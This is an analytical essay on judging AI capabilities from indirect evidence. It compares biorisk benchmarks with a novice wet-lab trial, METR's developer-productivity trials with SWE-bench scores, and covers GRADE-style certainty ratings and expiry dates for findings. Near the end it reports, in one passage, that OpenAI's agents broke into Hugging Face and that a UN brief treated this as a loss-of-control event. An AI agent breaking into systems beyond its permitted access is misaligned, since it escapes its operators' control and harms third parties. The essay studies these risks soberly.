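By June 2025, models were beating experts on most of the biology benchmarks that developers used. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, examined what eight developers had published about their biological evaluations. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had run any. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought the Virology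 Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, was the most informative benchmark. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

Most of the other evaluations were hard to interpret because the developers gave so few details. For example, Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and set a threshold for concern at five times the performance of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the possible range.

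Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations made it plausible that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but weren't strong evidence that it could. They therefore largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They also argued that a low benchmark score is more reassuring than a high score is alarming. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help much with it, but a model that can answer them may still be of little help to someone who has never handled the equipment.

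Bayes' rule shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could substantially help a novice. Suppose also that 95% of models that could do so get a high benchmark score, as do 60% of models that couldn't. A low score then reduces the probability from 20% to 3%, while a high score raises it only to 28%. Once nearly every new model gets a high score, the benchmark can no longer distinguish models that could give this help from those that couldn't.

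The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both found that hardly anyone had studied the physical work. Peppin and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the risk, while Ho and Berg took it as a reason not to rule it out.

### What forecasters expected

Neither review made a numerical prediction that a trial could contradict, but other experts did. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

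In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial before anyone knew them. The forecasters were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). They estimated what percentage of novices would complete three core tasks, with and without AI.

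| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so this could be chance. Or perhaps they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner.

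### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks between June and August 2025. Three of the tasks represented the core of a process for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Participants had an equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions or human help. The scientists who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

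Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above that of the group without AI.

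Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore added an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped. For the core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

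The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The 22 comparisons are far from independent, which makes this weaker evidence than it appears. The steps within a task follow one another, so people who got ahead at an early step counted again at the later ones.

The trial contradicted the forecast success rates much more clearly than the forecast effect of AI. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about what novices could do in eight weeks. They expected 27% of people with AI to succeed, but a 95% interval around the actual result, four successes in 77, reaches only about 13%. Their median forecasts, 12% without AI and 27% with it, imply that AI would make success a little more than twice as likely, and every interval above includes an effect of that size. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, reasonably concludes in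 its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that AI probably didn't have a large effect, but that measuring the effect precisely would take more participants.

The trial neither confirms nor refutes what Ho and Berg concluded from the benchmarks. They had said only that substantial help was plausible, and a result compatible with anything from harm to a doubling doesn't change that conclusion much. The result is evidence against the view that expert-level benchmark scores mean a novice with AI would work like an expert. The forecasters' reaction seems proportionate. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

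### Why the benchmarks and the trial differ

The obvious mismatch is in the outcome, because answering questions about laboratory work is a surrogate for doing it. A study of similar models, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much this matters. In it, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, some for many hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This study also had human users and a comparison group, so those features can't explain why the benefit was so much smaller in the laboratory.

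But the two ratios aren't directly comparable. In the laboratory trial, 55% of people without AI succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, so even a perfect success rate with AI would have been only 1.8 times as high. A fourfold increase is possible only when 25% or fewer succeed without AI. The two studies also had different participants and tasks, so the outcomes they measured may not explain the whole difference between the ratios.

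A second mismatch is that a benchmark usually tests a model alone, while the trial tested a model together with a person who had to know what to ask it and when to doubt the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work.

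### A 2025 trial as evidence about 2026 models

The trial directly tested novices using mid-2025 models, so it is only indirect evidence about novices using late-2026 models. New models came out even during the trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Today's models may well help more, and users may also have become better at getting help from AI.

Other differences made the task easier than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and switched off the safety filters. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment without attracting attention and would normally face those filters, but could spend more than eight weeks on the project. Because some differences make the risk look higher and others make it look lower, the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk. Hong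 and colleagues advise against using it as a worst-case estimate.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. But they had been wrong about the first trial and had just seen its result, so they may have kept these predictions close to it.

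In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model between trials. He puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million and estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The plan depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which they can't do once they have released the model for download.

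### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, the best models could solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and METR had just found that AI could do tasks that take people an hour or two. Nobody had formally combined these results to predict how much AI would help programmers, but many experts expected AI to make programmers faster.

METR tested how AI affects the speed of experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In an August post on how it communicates its research, METR worried that people might conclude from this result that AI tools weren't useful at all (METR, 2025). The trial covered one kind of developer using the tools of early 2025, and it measured how much AI helped experts,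 not what an agent can do by itself.

One possible explanation is that passing a benchmark's tests isn't enough to make code acceptable. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted.

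The reviewers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to make a score of 100% mean doing as well as the human patches. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. Without it, the gap would have been 35 points, and a reader might have blamed the models for the reviewers' strictness toward all patches. METR's figures imply that the models passed the benchmark's tests on about 56% of tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 31% after the adjustment.

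This could turn an expected benefit into a loss. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes alone, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 25 minutes, and the developer has to start again if the agent's patch is unusable. With a 56% success rate, the average time is 25 + 0.44 × 60, or about 51 minutes, 14% less than working alone. With a 31% success rate, it is about 66 minutes, 11% more. The 25 minutes is invented, and real developers can repair a patch instead of discarding it, so this isn't an estimate of the slowdown. METR says only that the gap perhaps makes its trial result slightly less surprising.

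The reviewers rejected some patches for poor style, but others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, while a person would normally revise after feedback, and that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The lack of feedback matters less for the 40-hour question, which also rules out feedback from people. The size of the tasks is a bigger concern, because the original human patches changed an average of about 17 lines. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores. The difference shrank from 9.6 percentage points a year to 4.1 when METR included only models that were the best available on release, and with so few models the difference could easily be due to chance.

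### The follow-up trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest that AI had begun to help, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

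METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Leaving the tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial could hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours without AI. AI reduces three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven. Using AI on all ten would cut the total from 50 hours to 38, a saving of 24%. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial will show no saving.

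For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This is likely but not certain, because the argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up most, and METR's first trial showed that their estimates of such effects can be quite unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing developers and tasks and gets a speedup of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so the result is better read as a test of how much selection could matter than as a best guess.

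The second trial addressed the question as directly as the first, but it was less trustworthy because AI had become so popular. Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long either task took. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If a study is missing the people and tasks that matter most, a reviewer shouldn't give its result extra weight just because it was randomised and matched the question.

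### Company records and software releases

Records from companies avoid some of these problems because nobody has to agree to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

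The company reached the target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the target was announced, rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and then kept rising as developers gained experience. The gradual rise could help explain why short trials find small effects, although the models also improved during those months.

A merged pull request is still a proxy for useful software. Once managers set a target for the number of pull requests, developers have a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months automated review covered more changes than people did. A change merged in 2026 may therefore have passed a different kind of check from one merged in 2024, and the count alone can't show whether the company produced twice as much useful software.

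Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Delay could explain part of the gap, since a product may take months to release, but a reviewer who used coding activity to predict releases would have greatly overestimated AI's effect on them.

In May, METR (2026) described evidence of this kind as large, cheap and broad, but usually subject to selection and hard to reason about. Such evidence has different weaknesses from a trial, so it is useful to combine the two. The later trial and the company records both suggest that AI was helping programmers by 2026, but their estimates of how much differ, partly because the trial measured time per task and the records counted finished pull requests.

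### What two cases can show

These two cases show that a mismatch between a benchmark and real work can be large enough to reverse or hide an expected benefit. The patch study measured such a mismatch directly. But two cases can't show how often indirect evidence gives the wrong answer, especially since people discuss these trials partly because the results were surprising. A trial that confirmed expectations would probably have attracted less attention.

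The cases aren't very independent either. In both, experts used benchmarks that tested AI alone to predict how much AI would help people, and they overestimated the benefit. The same mistake in that step could explain both errors. The earlier review of step-by-step prompting is a counterexample, because the researchers' own tests confirmed the pattern they had found in other people's papers. But both the papers and the new tests used benchmark scores, so the review required a much smaller inference.

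Using these gaps as a standard correction would also be a mistake. The 24-point figure comes from small patches by models released up to September 2025, so it shouldn't be subtracted from every coding score. The trials are even less useful as a correction for autonomous agents. A developer who works more slowly with AI may be spending the time on instructions and checks that an agent working alone wouldn't need, so the slowdown doesn't show that the agent would fail. The patch study is more relevant to the 40-hour question because it measured whether people would accept the agent's work.

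To better judge how indirect evidence performs, reviewers would need to write down many more predictions before the direct result is known, as Parry and colleagues did. A reviewer of the 40-hour question could easily do this by predicting what share of a company's next 20 week-long projects an agent will finish acceptably, then comparing the prediction with the result. A single comparison would mostly test that prediction, but a collection that includes the correct predictions would begin to show which mismatches matter and by how much.

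## Stating how certain the answer is and how long it holds

Reviewers have to tell readers how far to trust an answer and when to stop relying on it. Medicine has a well-developed way of stating how certain an answer is. Stating how long the answer holds matters more for AI than for most drugs, because a new model can overturn a conclusion within months.

### From five problems to four levels

GRADE's levels describe how close the stated answer is likely to be to the truth. High certainty means the reviewer is very confident that the stated answer is close to the true one. Moderate certainty means they are probably close but could differ substantially. Low certainty means the true answer may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is.

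All five problems that can lower the level occur in AI evaluation. Undetected cheating is a risk of bias, and an unexplained 30-point gap between two tests of the same agent is inconsistency. Self-contained tasks are indirect evidence about work in an existing code base. A time horizon with an interval from 5 to 66 hours is imprecise, and a developer that publishes only its best score creates publication bias.

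*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that reviewers rate certainty separately for each outcome because a flaw can affect one outcome and not another. One report could therefore support high certainty that an agent's code passes automatic tests but very low certainty that an engineer would accept it.

Under GRADE, evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the plausible biases would all have worked against the finding. The last reason partly fits OpenAI's figures on tasks of four to eight hours, because such short tasks should have favoured the agents and the answer was still no. If a company's account of its own agents starts at low, the deduction for indirectness takes it to very low, and the bias against the finding is an argument for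 returning it to low. GRADE advises caution about raising a rating that the reviewer has already lowered, so another reviewer could defend very low.

### How far raters agree

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) pointed out that few people had tested GRADE empirically, although it was already in wide use. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports a small recent check, in which one reviewer rated evidence alongside each of three colleagues. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.5 with one colleague, 0.75 with another and perfect with the third. When the same pairs used a checklist for the quality of systematic reviews, their agreement was between 0.88 and 1. Three pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the range suggests that a GRADE rating depends noticeably on who gives it.

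Some reviewers redo other people's ratings rather than rely on them. For *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, two reviewers rated every outcome again because earlier reviews might have differed in strictness.

Fixed rules can make two raters agree, but different teams choose different rules. *The psychological characteristics behind talented soccer players* lowers a comparison's rating by one level for inconsistency when I², the share of variation that chance doesn't explain, reaches 25%, and by two levels when it exceeds 75%. It deducts another level for imprecision if the comparison has fewer than 800 participants. *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution* deducts only one level for inconsistency, when I² reaches 75%, and its threshold for a small sample is 300 participants. Suppose a comparison has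 500 participants, a clear effect and an I² of 60%. The first set of rules lowers its rating by two levels, one for inconsistency and one for imprecision, while the second doesn't lower it at all.

A threshold for I² can also penalise careful work, because I² rises as evaluators use more tasks. In the earlier example of ten agents, using a quarter as many tasks would have lowered I² from 80% to 50%. Both sets of rules would then have deducted one level less for inconsistency, although the evidence about each agent would have been worse.

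Critics call GRADE subjective. Its defenders reply that reviewers must give a reason for every deduction, so a reader who disagrees with one can find it and change the rating. This is a fair defence of the written reasons, but less so of the final label. Critics also complain that GRADE favours randomised trials, which are rare in some fields. Reviewers can now start non-randomised studies at high certainty if they assess bias with a stricter tool, but they often deduct so much for bias that the studies end up at low anyway.

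Nearly every answer about AI that relies on indirect evidence would be rated low or very low certainty. A rating that hardly ever changes doesn't help a manager choose between two agents, so the reasons for the rating need to appear beside it.

### Two scales for mixed evidence

GRADE works best when the studies estimate the same effect. Reviewers have developed other scales for evidence that includes interviews, models, experiments and observations.

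| Scheme | What it rates | What the reviewer considers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | An estimate for one outcome | Risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision, publication bias | Four levels of certainty |
| GRADE-CERQual | A finding from qualitative studies, such as interviews | Flaws in method, fit between finding and data, amount and richness of data, relevance | Four levels of confidence |
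| Climate panel | Any scientific finding | Evidence (limited, medium or robust) and agreement (low, medium or high) | Five levels of confidence, sometimes with a probability |

CERQual's relevance categories are useful for AI because they distinguish kinds of mismatch. Evidence has indirect relevance if it comes from a different setting that stands in for the target, partial relevance if it covers only part of the target, and unclear relevance if the reviewer can't tell how relevant it is. For the 40-hour question, the study of agents doing open-ended research is indirect, and OpenAI's records are partial because they cover one employer. Sumner's account of porting Bun is unclear until the reviewer knows how much he guided the agents. Under GRADE, all three would be deductions. CERQual's categories also help the reviewer decide what to do next, such as looking for records from other employers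 or asking Sumner.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, rates the strength of evidence separately from how well it agrees. A question nobody has studied and one with fifty conflicting studies are both uncertain, but more research of the same kind would help much more with the first. For the claim that agents finish fewer than half of week-long projects alone, the evidence is limited and agreement is low, since company records and extrapolated benchmarks support different conclusions. For the claim that time horizons have grown exponentially, agreement is high, but it deserves less weight than usual because most measurements rely on similar self-contained tasks.

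The climate panel also attaches probabilities to certain words. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. It normally uses these terms only for findings in which it has high confidence. Reviewers who use GRADE usually write that a treatment "probably" works if certainty is moderate and "may" work if certainty is low. A reader who sees "probably" in an AI report can't know which convention applies unless the writer gives a number.

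### Confidence in two international reports

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises for governments the research on AI capabilities and risks, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Its executive summary states confidence in ordinary words. It describes the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread, and says it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity statement could mean that few people have studied the question or that the studies conflict, and the climate panel's scale would distinguish between the two.

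The report is more informative about where its evidence comes from. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base uneven, with robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media but mostly modelling, laboratory studies and theory on risks from future capabilities. Each section lists evidence gaps, and the report gives December 2025 as the cut-off for its sources. It is also fairly precise about coding, stating that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. That claim would be easier to check if it gave a success rate instead of "reliably".

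In July, the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report that represents a "broad consensus" among its members, though none of them has to endorse every point. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had such a consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel doesn't grade confidence on a scale in the report's introduction or its list of evidence gaps. It could still adopt a scale for its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

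A consensus rule keeps out eccentric claims, but readers can't tell a finding that barely passed from one that nobody doubts. For example, the panel writes that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, while the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The claim about expertise fits the study of novices working at computers much better than the laboratory trial, which was inconclusive about whether AI helped. Separate ratings for computer work and laboratory work would have made this difference clear.

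The panel does better where it presents conflicting results side by side. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel plausibly infers that institutions matter, but the two results may also differ because they cover different workers.

In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. According to the accompanying press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That wording avoids both common mistakes with indirect evidence, but it doesn't show governments how likely the panel thinks a severe loss of control is.

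### Three versions of one finding

A reviewer could sum up the evidence on the 40-hour question in at least three ways.

"AI agents can now do a software engineer's week of work" overstates the answer. It generalizes from a few successes, some on unusually well-specified tasks, to everything an engineer might do in a week. It also omits the success rate and whether the agents had help.

An answer such as "Agents show promise on longer software projects, but results vary and more research is needed" is too vague to be useful. It would have been just as true in 2024, and no result from a company's next 20 projects could show that it was wrong.

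A well-calibrated version might be:

> As of November 2026, the strongest publicly available agents can finish some coding projects that take a skilled engineer a week. They probably (80%) finish fewer than half of such projects in an existing code base without human help and to the customer's satisfaction. Certainty is low, and the second sentence expires at the end of March 2027.

| Words | What they commit the reviewer to |
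|---|---|
| As of November 2026 | The reviewer has checked for new evidence up to that month |
| Strongest publicly available agents | Unreleased models and settings that customers can't buy don't count |
| Can finish some | At least one genuine success, with no claim about how often |
| Coding projects that take a skilled engineer a week | One coherent piece of work, timed for a person who doesn't use AI |
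| Probably (80%) | If the reviewer made ten such statements, about eight should turn out to be right |
| Fewer than half | A success rate of 55% would prove the sentence wrong, and one of 45% would not |
| In an existing code base | A new program written from nothing doesn't count |
| Without human help | A project fails if somebody corrects the agent's work after the start |
| To the customer's satisfaction | Passing automatic tests isn't enough |
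| Certainty is low | One good direct study could change the 80% a great deal |
| Lapses at the end of March 2027 | After that date, the reviewer no longer stands behind the second sentence |

The 80% is the reviewer's estimate of the odds, and the low certainty means that little evidence supports that estimate, so the two are compatible. A person can give even odds on a coin before the first toss or after a thousand tosses, but ten heads in a row would change the odds much only in the first case.

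The 80% is a judgement based more on OpenAI's records of real work than on time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The remaining 20% is the chance that the benchmarks are the better guide. A reviewer who trusts company records less might reasonably say 65%.

### Living reviews and expiry dates

A living review is one that reviewers keep up to date, usually by repeating the search at fixed intervals and adding new studies. This is worth the effort if the question matters for a decision, certainty is low and new evidence is likely to arrive soon. The 40-hour question meets all three conditions.

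Repeating a statistical test at each update raises the chance of a false finding. If two treatments are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding a difference. Testing five times as the data accumulate raises that chance to about 14%. Reviewers therefore need to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before they change the conclusion.

A living review of AI evaluations has to retire old records as well as add new ones because the models keep changing, whereas a medical living review mostly accumulates studies of the same treatment. A result for a 2025 model remains true of that model, but it becomes a worse guide to the best model available. If the best models' 50% time horizon doubles every four months, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2<sup>6/4</sup>, or about 2.8. The UN panel cites a study that found a doubling time of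 four to seven months for certain software tasks. The choice within that range makes a large difference, since at seven months the factor would be only about 1.8.

| Age of the figure | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The half-hour figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is based on evidence from before December 2025. If the tasks that agents can reliably complete have lengthened at these rates, the equivalent figure in late 2026 would be about 100 minutes to four hours.

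A reviewer can use the same arithmetic to choose an expiry date for an answer. The time until the horizon reaches a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold / current horizon). A 20-hour horizon is one doubling away from a 40-hour threshold, so the answer that an agent has not reached that threshold would hold for four months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one.

OpenAI's agents finish about 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. With a slope of 0.6, METR's equation gives them a horizon of just under three hours, which at the faster rate would reach 40 hours in about 15 months. But the slope comes from different tasks, and a reviewer might well think the true horizon could be five times longer, in which case it would reach 40 hours in about six months. The figures date from September 2026, so the second sentence of the finding should lapse at the end of March 2027.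 A major new model or a direct test of week-long projects would be a reason to revise it sooner.

The first sentence needs no such date, because once an agent has genuinely finished a week-long project, later agents can only add to the evidence that it's possible. The sentence could still become false for publicly available agents if developers withdrew the models that succeeded or restricted what customers could do with them.

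When a conclusion that agents cannot do a task passes its expiry date, the reviewer no longer has good evidence either way about the current models. The expiry doesn't make the conclusion false or give the reviewer any more reason to think that agents can do the task. The same is true of a claim that a safeguard works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether this refutes the statement depends on the definition. The incident doesn't meet the report's definition, because OpenAI regained control. The UN panel's brief uses a broader definition, which requires only that people can't reliably direct, constrain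 or stop a system. The February statement may have been correct, but it described the models of 2025, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about those of late 2026.

### Acting on indirect evidence

Governments often have to decide before direct evidence exists, and people disagree about whether they should. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, partly because he thought it wasn't based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. The general argument for waiting is that early rules may not work and can be hard to remove. The early use of hydroxychloroquine for covid-19 gives this argument some support.

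Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. A risk that is hard to study, or that only a developer can study, will seldom meet that standard, however serious it is. They also point out that industries have used calls for evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

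The tobacco example supports only part of the argument. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing strong evidence. The example shows how companies can abuse a demand for proof, but not that governments should act when the evidence is weak. Fossil fuels are a closer comparison, because in 1985 the case for concern relied more on physical theory and models.

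Much of the dispute comes from treating how certain the evidence is and what to do about it as one question. Under GRADE, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence, and a guideline panel then decides separately what to recommend. A panel can make a strong recommendation on indirect evidence, as one did when it recommended against the covid-19 antibody treatments after omicron spread.

How much evidence a rule needs depends on how much of a burden it imposes and how much harm it could prevent. If a rule imposes a burden of 1 and would prevent a harm of 50 on the same scale if the risk is real, it is worth having when the probability of the risk is above 2%. If the burden is 20, the probability has to be above 40%. People who want direct evidence can fairly object that the estimate of harm is often a guess too, and that a large enough guess would justify almost any rule.

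Casper and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They discuss 15 goals of this kind and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. Such rules are usually less burdensome than restrictions on development, and they produce the direct evidence that the other side wants. They still impose some burden, and officials have to use indirect evidence to decide what companies should report. For the 40-hour question, a useful rule would require companies that publish success rates for their agents to state how often people stepped in and what the companies counted as stepping in.
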